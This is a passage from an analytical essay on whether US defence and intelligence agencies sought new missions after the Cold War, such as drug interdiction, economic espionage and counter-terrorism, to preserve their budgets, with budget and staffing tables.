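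| Ship days | About 4,800 in fiscal 1992 | About 1,800 in fiscal 1999 |

According to GAO, the decline happened because defence budgets were shrinking and the Pentagon ranked drug work below missions, such as peacekeeping, that might bring troops into contact with hostile forces. Southern Command still asked for more intelligence and reconnaissance flights in the late 1990s, but in fiscal year 1999 the Pentagon met only 43 percent of its requests. John Mica, a Florida congressman who had asked for GAO's review, raised the fall in flights and ships on the House floor in February 2000, according to the Congressional Record (2000).

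Cocaine use and prices stayed relatively stable through the 1990s, while military surveillance first grew and then shrank by about two thirds. This suggests the surveillance made little difference, though the comparison is rough because the Coast Guard and the Customs Service made up some of the shortfall. Eleven years after Congress created the mission, the Pentagon still had no set of measures for judging whether the mission was working, and GAO could not say how the cuts had affected it. Mabry conceded that tracking real smugglers was better practice for war than tracking dummy targets. Rodrigues was less sure, because some aircraft and ship crews on drug patrols received little training for their wartime jobs.

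### From fighting wars to fighting crime

The political scientists Peter Andreas and Richard Price thought the drug mission was part of a much larger change. In *From War Fighting to Crime Fighting* (2001), they argue that most advanced states were coming to define security less as deterring invasion and more as deterring people from breaking the law. In the United States, officials talked more about crime when they talked about security. Police forces adopted military hardware and technology, and soldiers carried out police operations at home and abroad. The work of detectives and spies also began to overlap. Andreas and Price describe this as both the militarization of policing and the "domestication of soldiering".

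The evidence on drugs supports much of this. Radar balloons monitored the southern border, army Green Berets taught raiding techniques to foreign forces, and the CIA set up a Counter Narcotics Center where, by Massing's count, about 100 people tracked the cartels. But the armed forces were less committed to crime-fighting than the argument suggests. While the change was supposedly speeding up, they cut their flying hours on smuggling routes by 68 percent, and as their budgets shrank they put peacekeeping and similar missions ahead of drug work. Politicians also drove most of the change, as they found it easier to send the navy after smugglers than to pay for a bigger Coast Guard.

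### Three meanings of economic espionage

In the early 1990s people used "economic espionage" for at least three kinds of work. Agencies could study foreign economies and governments for American officials, using secret sources where necessary. They could catch foreign spies who were stealing from American companies. Or they could steal secrets from foreign companies and give them to American ones.

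The CIA had studied foreign economies for decades. Officials told Time in 1993 that the agencies routinely collected intelligence on other governments' positions in trade talks, banking decisions and possible breakthroughs in foreign laboratories. Gates wanted to do more of this. In his Detroit speech in April 1992, he said the agencies' first economic task was to support policymakers, and that they should also watch foreign progress in advanced technologies, "by no means solely military".

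Kober, the Cato Institute analyst who had doubted Gates's survey of the departments, found this alarming. He thought agencies that existed to warn of attacks should not follow technology that mattered only commercially, because by that reasoning the whole economy would become a matter of national security. He also doubted that they would do the work well. George Shultz, Reagan's Secretary of State, told Time that the agencies had been very good at counting tanks and missiles but had repeatedly misread political and economic situations.

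The demand for agencies to steal secrets for companies came mostly from outside the agencies. Dennis DeConcini, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee from 1993, told the Los Angeles Times that if Mitsubishi were building a semiconductor three generations ahead of its rivals, he thought the United States should find out what it could, if necessary through "surreptitious activities". He saw no great need for Ford to know about Toyota's next clutch. Stansfield Turner, the former CIA director, asked why a country that spied for military security shouldn't spy for economic security. In the summer of 1992 the committee discussed the idea with leading executives and intelligence experts. Opinion was divided, but Kober reports considerable enthusiasm.

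Gates said that American intelligence "does not, should not, and will not engage in industrial espionage". He and other officials feared that passing secrets to companies would anger other countries, expose the agencies' sources and cause legal trouble over which industries or companies to help. Kober thought these fears were justified and expected subtler corruption to follow, with companies competing for the favour of intelligence officials because a single tip might be worth millions of dollars. The Christian Science Monitor's *Business Intelligence And CIA Don't Mix* objected in April 1993 that companies were closer to the information they needed and better at interpreting it.

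Gates's refusal is harder to explain than the Pentagon's, because the CIA had just lost its main target. But the new mission might not have brought him any more money, since DeConcini, who wanted the agencies to spy for companies, was also trying to cut their budget. Spying for companies could also have damaged relations with allied services in Europe and Japan, whose help Gates needed against terrorism and the spread of weapons. Studying foreign economies carried less of this risk, and cabinet officials had asked for it.

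### French spies, American spies and the 1996 Act

French spying gave the agencies their best argument for protecting American companies. France's foreign intelligence service had targeted IBM. *The Market for Spies*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book by the journalist John Fialka, reports that the FBI and CIA worked together to find French agents inside the company's headquarters. In 1993 the CIA officially warned American companies that French spies would seek their trade secrets at the Paris Air Show. Hughes Aircraft did not attend, and Pratt & Whitney decided not to exhibit a new jet-engine nozzle. Claude Silberzahn, who lost his job as head of the French service after the dispute, told Time that modern espionage was "essentially economic, scientific, technological and financial".

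The French retaliated in February 1995 by accusing five Americans of spying and asking them to leave the country. Four had diplomatic cover at the American embassy and the other posed as a private citizen. French officials said the five had been trying to buy information on subjects including France's position in world trade talks. The story reached the newspapers two months before a presidential election, and many people in Paris suspected the interior minister, Charles Pasqua, of using it to distract from a wiretapping scandal.

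If the French account was right, the CIA was stealing economic secrets for American negotiators, which Gates had never ruled out. Dreyfuss, in *The CIA Crosses Over*, a *Mother Jones* article, claimed that the agency was going further and had expanded a secret programme to spy on America's economic competitors. By his account, William Casey, who ran the CIA under Reagan, had revived that programme in the 1980s, so it did not begin as a replacement for the Soviet mission. Kober, in *Why spy?*, later accused the Clinton administration of diverting the agencies from serious threats to economic espionage. The administration insisted that it did not pass trade secrets to American companies, and the Paris affair did not prove that it did.

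The FBI wanted a new law against economic espionage. In 1992 it had moved 425 agents out of counterintelligence, according to Time, and those who remained needed work other than following Russian diplomats. Its director, Louis Freeh, told Congress in February 1996 that the bureau's economic espionage caseload had doubled and that the suspects came from 23 countries. He complained that prosecutors had to rely on old laws about stolen property, which judges did not always apply to information. Companies also wanted a stronger law. Clinton signed the Economic Espionage Act that October. It made stealing trade secrets a federal crime, with a maximum sentence of 15 years for thefts that benefited a foreign government and 10 years for ordinary commercial thefts.

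This is the clearest case of an agency asking for new work and getting it. The bureau could point to a real gap in the law, but its figures counted investigations, which it opened itself. Prosecutors won their first convictions for stealing on behalf of a foreign government only in 2006. For the ten years before that, they used the Act mainly against dishonest employees and commercial rivals. Foreign spying may still have been common in those years, since governments often prefer to expel spies quietly, and a trial can reveal the secrets it is meant to protect.

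### ECHELON and the question of bribes

European politicians suspected that American eavesdroppers were doing what Gates had said they would not. They focused on ECHELON, a system that the United States ran with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand to intercept satellite communications and search them for key words. In a report for the European Parliament, the British journalist Duncan Campbell highlighted two contracts. In 1994 the French company Thomson-CSF lost an order for a surveillance system in the Amazon to the American company Raytheon, and Airbus lost a large Saudi order to Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. In both cases American intelligence had reportedly picked up evidence of bribes.

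James Woolsey, by then out of office, replied in the Wall Street Journal in March 2000. He admitted that the United States had spied on European companies and said it had done so because they paid bribes. He said that the agencies told the companies' American competitors nothing, and that American officials instead complained to the government whose officials were taking the bribes. He also mocked the idea that the United States would want to steal European technology, most of which he thought was not worth stealing.

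The Parliament set up a temporary committee that July, and its rapporteur, Gerhard Schmid, completed his report a year later. The committee had no doubt that the interception system existed but thought it was probably less powerful than the press had suggested. It found no proven case of the Americans using the system to win business for their companies. But it warned that an agency that listened to contract negotiations to detect bribes could easily use what it heard for commercial purposes. The Parliament adopted the findings on 5 September 2001, six days before al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States.

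Woolsey's explanation weakens the distinction that Gates had relied on. If Washington tells a foreign government that a French company has paid a bribe, and the contract then goes to an American company, that company has profited from espionage without receiving any secrets. Gates had allowed for this in 1992, when he told Time that the CIA could help by identifying foreign governments that colluded with their own companies to America's disadvantage. Even so, stopping bribery is a better reason to spy than copying a semiconductor, particularly as American law had banned American companies from bribing foreign officials since 1977. The policy would have been more credible if American agencies had looked as hard for bribes by American companies.

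### Which missions the agencies wanted

| Work | Who pressed for it | How the agency responded |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting drug shipments | Congress, later Bush and Cheney | Defence secretaries resisted until 1989; the Pentagon later gave the work low priority |
| Drug operations in Latin America | Congress and the White House | Southern Command wanted more |
| Studying foreign economies | Government departments | The CIA's leaders welcomed it |
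| Catching spies in American companies | Companies and the FBI | The FBI asked for a stronger law |
| Exposing bribes by foreign companies | Woolsey, among others | The CIA accepted it |
| Stealing secrets for American companies | DeConcini, some executives and former officials | Gates refused |

The self-preservation view explains the behavior of whole agencies poorly. Carlucci and Gates each fought off work that influential politicians wanted them to do, and Carlucci's department gave up much of the drug mission as soon as it could. The view better explains the behavior of particular units. Southern Command and the FBI's spy-catchers had both lost much of their old work, and both asked for more of the new. The Joint Chiefs' reported advice to Weinberger suggests that even a department's leaders can disagree about a mission.

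Public reluctance can also be a bargaining position. By resisting the House's order, Carlucci got a cheaper task and kept his troops from having to make arrests. But the Pentagon also cut its flights by two thirds while Southern Command and members of Congress were asking for more, which it would have had little reason to do if it had secretly wanted the drug mission.

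## Whether the new threats were real: terrorism before September 2001

Al-Qaeda, unlike drug smugglers and commercial spies, attacked the United States, so terrorism is the hardest case for anyone who thinks the agencies' new missions were pretexts. It is also awkward for the agencies' defenders, because officials in the 1990s found it easier to warn about terrorism than to move people and money to deal with it.

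### From Lockerbie to the bin Laden unit

The CIA and FBI took on new counterterrorism work before the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, so these early steps could not have been a response to losing the Soviet enemy. The CIA set up its Counterterrorist Center in 1986, after its director, William Casey, pressed for it and a task force under Vice President George H. W. Bush endorsed the idea. The FBI sent officials to work there, according to *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter in the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. Congress also authorised the FBI in 1986 to investigate terrorist attacks on Americans abroad.

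In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan American Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Early evidence pointed first to Syria and then to Iran, but the Center reserved judgment. In 1991 the Center helped FBI technicians identify a small fragment as part of a Libyan timing device. Libya eventually acknowledged responsibility.

On 26 February 1993, the same month James Woolsey told senators about "poisonous snakes", a truck bomb exploded beneath the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people and injuring more than a thousand. The FBI quickly arrested one of the plotters, who had rented the truck, reported it stolen and kept calling the rental office to get back his $400 deposit. The 9/11 Commission admired the investigation but thought its success had misled people. Prosecutors collect evidence against the people on trial, and nobody had the job of working out who else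 might attack. The public paid more attention to the man who wanted his deposit back than to Ramzi Yousef, who planted the bomb and later said he had hoped to kill 250,000 people.

In January 1996 the CIA and other agencies created a unit to track Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader. Al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa in August 1998. That December George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, wrote in a memo to his colleagues, "We are at war." The FBI apparently never received the memo, according to Amy Zegart's *Spying Blind* (2007), a study of why the CIA and FBI failed to adapt to terrorism.

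### More money, but few analysts

The House and Senate intelligence committees held their own investigation, the Joint Inquiry, in 2002. Its *Counterterrorism Resources* found that counter-terrorism spending at least doubled at most agencies in the decade before the attacks, while funding for their other work fell or stayed flat. Zegart says direct counter-terrorism spending roughly quintupled. Neither figure is precise, because the agencies budgeted for officers and satellites without tracking what they worked on. One CIA officer abroad might report on local politics, an arms shipment and a terrorist group.

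The number of CIA staff working on al-Qaeda almost doubled between the embassy bombings and September 2001, but few of them were analysts. The Joint Inquiry counted nine in the Counterterrorist Center in 1999 and eight elsewhere in the agency. The FBI had fewer than ten analysts supporting al-Qaeda cases and only one studying the group's broader strategy. Its counter-terrorism budget tripled in the mid-1990s, but its spending stayed fairly constant from fiscal year 1998 to 2001. The 9/11 Commission found that in 2000, two years after making terrorism a top priority, the bureau still had twice as many agents working on drugs as on terrorism. New agents spent three days of a 16-week course on counter-terrorism and counterintelligence combined.

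Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, blamed the people who controlled his budget. He testified that for fiscal years 2000 to 2002 he had asked for 1,895 more people for counter-terrorism and received 76. His critics said he could have moved people he already had. A commission staff report published by Salon (2004) quotes Janet Reno, the attorney general, as saying that Freeh refused to shift available money to counter-terrorism.

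The CIA was open to the same criticism. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counter-terrorism at the White House, told the Joint Inquiry that his office had repeatedly asked the agency to find lower-priority programmes to cut. The CIA replied that there were none anywhere in the intelligence budget. It paid for most of its later work on al-Qaeda with supplemental appropriations, extra money that Congress granted after attacks and other emergencies, which made it hard to plan ahead. In an April 2000 document published by the National Security Archive, the CIA wrote that the bin Laden unit would "move from offensive to defensive posture" because of budget constraints. The White House had not yet approved the next supplemental.

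This looks like self-preservation, though the danger was real. Agency managers treated it as a reason to ask for a larger total budget and left their other programmes alone. They also had a reasonable excuse, because their customers would not give up any of the work already being done for them. Michael Hayden, who ran the National Security Agency, testified that when he tried to move money internally in 2000, the rest of the intelligence community would not accept it. Tenet pointed out that in early 1999, just after he had declared war on al-Qaeda, he had to assign more than 800 analysts to support NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo.

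### Mueller's catastrophe quota

The political scientist John Mueller thought that most of the decade's alarm was unjustified. In *The Catastrophe Quota* (1994) he argued that as the big problems of the previous half-century were resolved, people went on looking for things to worry about and found them. He named five ways of doing it:

- People simplified the past, so that the Cold War seemed more orderly than it had been.
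- They concentrated on Europe, where Yugoslavia was at war, although Latin America and East Asia had become calmer.
- They changed definitions. "Weapons of mass destruction" had once meant nuclear weapons, but the phrase now covered chemical weapons, which kill far fewer people.
- They raised standards and complained that the world was turbulent, as if it had ever been anything else.
- They promoted problems that had previously seemed minor.

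Mueller counted terrorism among the problems that had been promoted after the Cold War. He said that all the threats Woolsey called snakes had also existed during the Cold War, and that some were now less of a concern. Terrorists had killed fewer Americans in the previous decade than lightning. Terrorist attacks had become less common since the late Cold War, apart from a rise during the Gulf War of 1991. He attributed the decline mostly to better prevention and policing.

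The death toll in the following years gave sceptics little reason to change their minds. This table uses Zegart's list of attacks on Americans by Islamist groups, which she took from the official inquiries.

| Year | Attack | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Two hotels in Yemen | 1 |
| 1993 | World Trade Center | 6 |
| 1993 | American helicopters in Somalia | 18 |
| 1995 | Saudi-American military facility in Riyadh | 7 |
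| 1996 | Khobar Towers, an American military residence in Saudi Arabia | 19 |
| 1998 | Embassies in Kenya and Tanzania | 224 |
| 2000 | The warship USS Cole in Yemen | 17 |

That makes 292 deaths in nine years, at most 77 of them American. The figure would be lower without Somalia, where soldiers died in a battle with local militias. The list leaves out the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, in which an American killed 168 people.

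Mueller was right that people were nostalgic for the Cold War. His idea of a quota is harder to test, because any new worry can count as evidence for it. Every year from 1994, the Director of Central Intelligence gave Congress a public assessment of threats to the country, and these assessments offer at least a rough check. Terrorism appeared in every one, had reached the top tier by 1998, and was ranked the greatest single threat by February 2001. The warnings grew stronger as the attacks grew worse, as one would hope from an honest assessor.

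Mueller could reply that his quota applied to the whole list and that the rest of it hardly shrank. By September 2001 the National Security Agency alone had more than 1,500 formal priorities. James Clapper, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had complained about the same problem to the Aspin-Brown Commission in May 1995. "I'll welcome the day when someone tells us what we can quit doing," he said, as Loch Johnson recalls in *Intelligence Collection Priorities in an Age of Renewed Superpower Conflict*. Johnson, an aide to Les Aspin, was in the room. Clapper's complaint suggests that much of the demand for new work came from outside the agencies. A full quota can also do damage, as it did when al-Qaeda had to compete for attention with everything else on the list.

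### What happened to 340 recommendations

Zegart reached almost the opposite conclusion from Mueller. In an article, *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies*, and later in her book, she argued that officials had understood the danger and known what was wrong with their agencies but had failed to fix it.

Tenet and Freeh answered such criticism with long lists of what they had done. Their agencies had created new units, posted more FBI staff abroad, and worked with foreign services to break up terrorist cells in about 20 countries. Zegart replied that change is not the same as adaptation. In her definition, an organisation adapts when it transforms what it does, or how it does it, enough to keep up with the world outside. To avoid judging the agencies with hindsight, she looked at what people had told them to do before 11 September.

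She collected unclassified studies of the CIA, the FBI, the intelligence community or American counter-terrorism published between January 1991 and September 2001. She started with 14 that the Joint Inquiry's staff had listed and dropped seven that were classified, came out too late or dealt with other agencies. She added five after searching a directory of government advisory bodies and interviewing officials. The final 12 were six reports by high-profile commissions, three by think tanks and three by the government itself.

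Together, the studies contained 559 recommendations. Zegart dropped 20 that proposed nothing concrete or dealt narrowly with saving money, and 25 whose outcome she could not determine. That left 514, of which 340 were about intelligence. Between June 2003 and January 2005, she asked people who had worked on the studies, and officials at the agencies concerned, what had happened to each recommendation. At least two people judged each one, and when they disagreed she used the more favourable answer.

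They told her that the government had fully carried out 35 of the 340 recommendations, or 10 percent. It had partly carried out 30, and another seven to an unknown extent. The other 268, or 79 percent, had led to no action (Zegart 2007). Some of the 35 successes had only called for further study. Most of the 340 dealt with problems that the official inquiries criticised again after the attacks, such as poor coordination between agencies, weak priorities, too few good human sources, and staff who lacked the right skills or did not share information.

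### Objections to the count

Most of the recommendations came to nothing, even leaving out those that may have been too recent to judge. The FBI's strategic plan, which supplied 54 of the recent ones, ran until 2003, and another 59 came from commissions that reported between 1999 and 2001. Of the other 227, at least 155, or 68 percent, came to nothing, and that minimum assumes the agencies ignored all 113.

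A more serious problem is that Zegart gives every recommendation the same weight. If several commissions ask for the same reform and Congress refuses, she counts several failures. The commissions also contradicted one another. Nine of the 12 studies recommended more aggressive use of human sources, while one recommended less, so no agency could have scored 100 percent. It is also hard to say how bad 10 percent is without knowing how often governments follow such advice in other fields.

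The count also doesn't show who was responsible. The Secretary of Defense controlled more than 80 percent of the intelligence budget, and many of the changes would have needed a new law or his consent. Zegart accepts this, and blames the nature of organisations, the self-interest of presidents, legislators and officials, and a fragmented system of government that makes reform hard to pass. Her finding is therefore about the whole American system, although readers may take it as a criticism of the CIA and FBI alone.

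The count also doesn't show that the reforms would have worked. Joshua Rovner and Austin Long debated Zegart's argument with her in *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006), and her own book gives a reason for doubt. Ninety-four of the recommendations called for better coordination. In 2004 Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to provide it, but by 2007 Zegart thought the law had left the intelligence community even more disjointed. She could reply that Congress gave the new director too little power. Still, some of the 268 recommendations might also have turned out badly, even if they sounded obvious in a commission's report.

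I would trust her simpler evidence of failure more than the count of recommendations. The FBI put terrorism in the top tier of its own 1998 plan but did not then move its staff to match.

### How to judge a warning

An agency's self-interest makes its warnings less informative, but it is not evidence that the danger is imaginary. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some group can carry out a major attack. If the danger is real, the agency will warn him nine times out of ten. Because warnings bring in money, it will also warn him six times out of ten when there is no danger. In 100 such cases he would hear nine true warnings and 54 false ones, so a warning should raise his estimate only to 14 percent. If the agency had nothing to gain and warned him only one time in ten when there was no danger, he would hear nine true warnings and nine false ones, and a warning should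 raise his estimate to 50 percent.

An attack does not prove that earlier warnings were sound, either. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of a catastrophic attack at 10 percent a year and an optimist puts it at 1 percent. Over ten years, the pessimist's estimate implies a 65 percent chance of at least one attack, and the optimist's about 10 percent. An attack in that period would therefore favour the pessimist's estimate by nearly seven to one. That is a good reason to listen to him more, but it doesn't show that his figure was correct. Someone who predicted an attack every year would also claim to have been right if one came in the tenth year, despite nine wrong predictions.

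It therefore matters what a warning was based on. Woolsey put terrorism on his list in February 1993, but the agencies did not start collecting intelligence on bin Laden aggressively until three years later, so his warning owed little to knowledge of al-Qaeda's plans. Tenet's warnings were much better founded. In February 1999, six months after al-Qaeda bombed two embassies, he named the enemy, telling senators in open session that there was "not the slightest doubt" that bin Laden and his allies were planning further attacks. He also wanted a bigger budget, but that does not make the warning less accurate.

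The sceptics' figures were accurate too, but counting past deaths is a poor way to estimate the risk of rare, very large attacks. In January 1995 the police in Manila discovered a plot by Yousef to blow up a dozen American airliners, because his bomb-making laboratory had accidentally exploded. If the plot had worked, the table above would look very different. The size of the enemy was also a poor guide to the risk. The 9/11 Commission observed that the September 2001 attackers were too few to fill a platoon and that the resources behind them were trivial by a government's standards.

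### Whether the response after 2001 was too large

The attacks did not change Mueller's mind. His 2003 paper, *Blip or Step Function?*, recalls earlier shocks that people wrongly expected to recur. The Korean War was not followed by others like it, and Fidel Castro's victory in Cuba was not repeated across Latin America. In *Simplicity and Spook* (2005), he argued that Americans had been exaggerating foreign threats since at least 1945. He also argued that by overreacting to terrorism, they could do themselves the kind of damage that terrorists wanted but could not inflict alone.

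Whether extra security spending is worth it depends largely on how much damage the attacks it prevents would cause. Suppose a government spends an extra $10 billion a year. If a typical attack would cause $500 million of damage, the spending has to prevent 20 attacks a year to pay for itself. If the main aim is to stop a $100 billion catastrophe, preventing one every ten years is enough. Sceptics usually have the smaller attacks in mind, while security officials are usually thinking of the catastrophe. Nobody can observe how many attacks the money prevented, so experience does little to settle the argument.

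One objection to Mueller comes from his own earlier work, in which he credited better prevention and policing with reducing terrorism by the early 1990s. If he was right, a low death toll may show that the spending works, and cutting it because few people are dying could be a mistake. But this argument can justify almost any budget unless there is some evidence that the particular measures helped. Zegart, who took the danger far more seriously than Mueller did, found little. She noted in 2007 that al-Qaeda had not attacked the American homeland again, but saw few signs that good intelligence was the reason. The CIA had tripled its number of trained clandestine officers since 2001, but she quotes John MacGaffin, a 31-year veteran of its clandestine service, as saying that hiring 50 percent more people would only produce "50 percent more of what you've got now."

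### What each explanation has to concede

People who favour the self-preservation view have to accept that this danger was real and that the agencies did too little about it. An FBI that cared only about finding a new enemy would not have kept twice as many agents on drugs as on terrorism. The view better explains why the agencies defended their existing programmes and relied on emergency money for al-Qaeda. It also fits Wilson's idea that officials prefer familiar work. The 9/11 Commission found that the FBI judged performance by arrests and convictions, so lengthy intelligence investigations did little for an agent's career.

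Some Cold War assets suited counterterrorism badly, which weakens the case that governments kept the agencies because they were useful. Best warned Congress in March 2001 that officers could not expect to meet terrorists at diplomatic receptions, where they had once cultivated Soviet officials. That year only a fifth of the CIA's new case officers were fluent in a non-Romance language, and according to Robert Baer, a former officer, none of the agency's case officers spoke Pashto, a major language of Afghanistan. Relations with foreign intelligence services adapted much better, and helped to break up terrorist cells in places where the CIA had few sources of its own.

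Securitization theory does not easily explain the years before the attacks. President Clinton mentioned terrorism in every State of the Union address from 1994, and in 1998 he told the United Nations that it was "a clear and present danger." He had the authority to make the claim, and the embassy bombings had just supported it. Congress gave him more money, but not powers comparable to those it granted after the September 2001 attacks killed almost 3,000 people.

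## Whether the new missions saved budgets and staff

The extra money for counter-terrorism went to agencies whose total budgets were shrinking. If officials took up new work to protect their institutions, as Niskanen's theory predicts, they had little success. Between 1989 and 1998, American defence spending fell by 30 percent after inflation, and intelligence spending fell by about a fifth. It is harder to say whether both would have fallen further without the new missions.

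Most of the figures below come from *Defense Budget for FY2003* (2002), a compilation by the Congressional Research Service. The dollar amounts are in 2003 prices and leave out the cost of the Gulf War, most of which allies paid. The GDP share for 1989 is an estimate from the years on either side.

| Fiscal year | Defence spending | Share of GDP | Active-duty troops | Intelligence spending | CIA staff |
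|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $415 billion | 6.1% | 2,151,000 | Secret | Secret |
| 1989 | $437 billion | About 5.6% | 2,130,000 | About $39 billion (estimate) | Secret |
| 1993 | $359 billion | 4.4% | 1,705,000 | About $37 billion (press) | Secret |
| 1996 | $316 billion | 3.5% | 1,472,000 | About $31 billion (estimate) | 8% above 1980 |
| 1997 | $314 billion | 3.3% | 1,440,000 | $31 billion (official) | Secret |
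| 1998 | $305 billion | 3.1% | 1,406,000 | $30 billion (official) | Secret |
| 2001 | $325 billion | 3.0% | 1,385,000 | Secret | Secret |

Between 1990 and 1998 the Pentagon's budget for buying weapons fell by 52 percent and its budget for military pay by 31 percent, but its budget for operating and maintaining the forces fell by only 9 percent. An army can stop buying tanks for several years because it still has the old ones, so some of the saving was only postponed spending. By 2002 the Pentagon was planning to spend 42 percent more on weapons in 2003 than it had in 1998.

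The decline also began before the Berlin Wall opened, so the loss of the Soviet enemy can't explain the first part of it. The amount Congress allowed the Pentagon to commit each year peaked in 1985 and had fallen by 10 percent by 1989. By 2000 it was 33 percent below its peak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Budget for FY2001*.

### Why the intelligence figures are uncertain

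The intelligence column is much less reliable than the others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending* (2007), Congress hid most intelligence money and staff inside the defence budget, and the government published an overall total for only two years of the decade. The totals were $26.6 billion for 1997 and $26.7 billion for 1998, and the government released them after the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that campaigns against excessive secrecy, sued for them. The group's *Intelligence Budget Data* shows no further official totals until the middle of the next decade.

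For other years there are mainly press estimates from unnamed officials. Sciolino gave $30 billion in February 1992. The Los Angeles Times gave about $29 billion for fiscal year 1993, and The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA Finds That End of Cold War Means Doing More With Less* gave about $28 billion in May 1993. The budget may have been falling, or the newspapers may have been counting different things.

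It is hard to decide what to count as intelligence spending. In 1994 the House Appropriations Committee accidentally published the government's intelligence budget request for the following year. The request was $16.3 billion for national agencies such as the CIA and $10.4 billion for tactical intelligence, which serves commanders in the field. Leaving out tactical intelligence would have made the budget look about 40 percent smaller, and the Pentagon could change either total by moving a programme from one category to the other.

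The 1989 figure in the table is an indirect estimate. The Aspin-Brown Commission's *The Cost of Intelligence* (1996) gave percentages but no dollar amounts, reporting that intelligence spending grew by 125 percent in real terms from 1980 to 1989 and then fell to 80 percent above its 1980 level. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending and Appropriations* (2013) estimated the peak by working backwards from the official 1997 total. The intelligence agencies were asked to confirm the result but did not.

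Estimates of the cut vary less than estimates of the budget. The commission put the cut at about 21 percent, and James Clapper, by then Director of National Intelligence, told senators in 2013 that it had been 23 percent. The 30 percent figure in some accounts looks too high, unless it refers to particular agencies or kinds of work.

### The satellite agency's unspent money

The Los Angeles Times reported in *Secret Agency Reportedly Salted Away $1-Billion Fund* (1995) that the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) had built up more than $1 billion in unspent funds without telling its superiors at the Pentagon and the CIA or its overseers in Congress. The newspaper also reported that the agency had done nothing illegal. John Deutch, then head of the CIA, ordered a restructuring.

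The amount may have been much larger. Wikipedia's article *National Reconnaissance Office* gives an eventual total of $3.8 billion and reports complaints that the agency had spent $300 million of its hoarded money on a new headquarters in Virginia. An encyclopedia article is weak support for such a large figure. If the total is right, the agency held more than half of its annual budget, which the trade magazine report *Spy Satellite Agency Mired in Bureaucracy* (1997) estimated at $6.2 billion. It also held nearly four times the $1 billion that Congress had cut from all the intelligence agencies in 1992.

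Launch delays could be an innocent explanation for the surplus, although it looks like Niskanen's "fat". Satellites take years to build, so the agency collected money ahead of time, and much of its 1996 budget reportedly went unspent because launches were late. The delays don't explain why nobody told Congress about the money.

The episode also makes the budget figures harder to interpret. An agency with a large reserve can lose part of its annual budget without cutting any work, so the fall in appropriations may be larger than the intelligence agencies' real losses in those years.

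### Who kept their jobs

Congress and the Bush administration agreed in 1991 to cut intelligence staff by 17.5 percent by 1997. President Clinton then ordered reductions across the government, and the agencies extended their cuts to 2001, for an expected total of about 24 percent. That was less than 3 percent a year, and the agencies managed most of the early cuts by not replacing people who left. The CIA's first buyout offered up to $25,000 each to as many as 400 people who agreed to retire. About 600 signed up, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993), and the agency asked some to wait because it thought that was too many to lose at once.

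Even after several years of cuts, the CIA had 8 percent more staff in 1996 than in 1980, when the Cold War was getting worse. The National Security Agency had 22 percent more. The Defense Intelligence Agency had 80 percent more, mainly because it had taken over work and staff from elsewhere. The National Reconnaissance Office had the largest budget of any intelligence programme but hardly appears in such counts, because private contractors did most of its work.

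The agencies' Soviet specialists fared much worse than these totals suggest. By early 1992 the CIA had cut its Soviet foreign policy staff by two thirds in two years and its weapons analysts by a quarter, Sciolino reported. It had closed its branch on Soviet-backed insurgencies and opened a centre on the spread of weapons with almost 100 experts. The new missions gave some of the agency's people other work but didn't stop its total staff from falling.

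In January 1992 the FBI made a similar change on a larger scale, moving more than 300 counterintelligence agents to work on gangs, drugs and violent crime. Time's later figure of 425 may include further transfers that year. Attorney General William Barr, who had made violent crime a priority, had asked the bureau for a study of its resources. The Los Angeles Times called the move the largest reallocation in the bureau's history. One official said that agents who had been "sitting in cars outside embassies" would now do the work they had joined the bureau to do.

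It is less clear whether the country needed the agents to work on violent crime. Attorney General Barr acknowledged that more than 95 percent of it fell under state and local jurisdiction, and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms was already arguing with the FBI over who should handle gangs. But the plan came from Barr, and the FBI's own counterintelligence agents were telling reporters that Russian espionage had not noticeably declined, so it looks more like an attorney general moving staff to a problem he cared about than an agency finding work for idle agents.

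The transfer did not protect the bureau's total staff at first. TRAC's *Growth in FBI Intelligence Officers Compared to Other Federal Staff* (2002), a table from a research centre at Syracuse University, shows that the bureau's full-time staff fell from 24,274 in 1992 to 22,875 in 1994. It then grew to 27,883 by 1999, while the federal civilian workforce kept shrinking. The number of staff classed as intelligence officers rose from 224 in 1992 to 1,025 in 1999.

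Of the agencies covered here, only the FBI clearly took up new work and ended the decade larger. But it had never depended much on the Soviet threat, and bombings in New York and Oklahoma City gave Congress good reasons to expand it. The growth in intelligence officers is also less impressive than it sounds, since the Joint Inquiry found fewer than ten analysts supporting the bureau's al-Qaeda cases.

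### The new missions were small beside the cuts

The counter-drug programme was too small to make up for the Pentagon's budget cuts. Annual defence spending fell by $132 billion between 1989 and 1998. At its peak, the programme's budget was $1.6 billion in 2003 prices, which was 0.4 percent of defence spending and a little over 1 percent of the fall.

Planning for wars against countries like Iraq and North Korea was on a much larger scale, because it determined the size of the whole force. Colin Powell's original plan, as set out by Snider, called for 12 active army divisions, 15 active fighter wings and 451 navy ships by 1995. The army had 12 divisions that year, but the air force had 13 wings and the navy only 373 ships. In 1996 the army fell to ten divisions. The new strategy did not keep the forces at the size Powell had said it required.

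From 1996 to 2001, however, the army kept its ten active divisions, the navy its 12 carriers and the air force about 13 active wings. The Pentagon was already working to Aspin's two-war standard. The navy's total fleet kept shrinking, to 316 ships, so the standard seems to have protected the units that appeared in war plans better than it protected everything else.

### Cuts after earlier wars

Spending fell far less after the Cold War than after the Second World War, but about as much as after Korea and Vietnam. The table uses the same series from the Congressional Research Service, in 2003 prices, and measures each fall from the peak to the low point before the next sustained rise. Its annual troop figures start in 1950.

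| War | Spending at peak | Spending at low point | Fall in spending | Fall in active-duty troops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | $1,118 billion (1945) | $108 billion (1948) | 90% | Not in the series |
| Korean War | $470 billion (1953) | $353 billion (1961) | 25% | 32% (1952 to 1960) |
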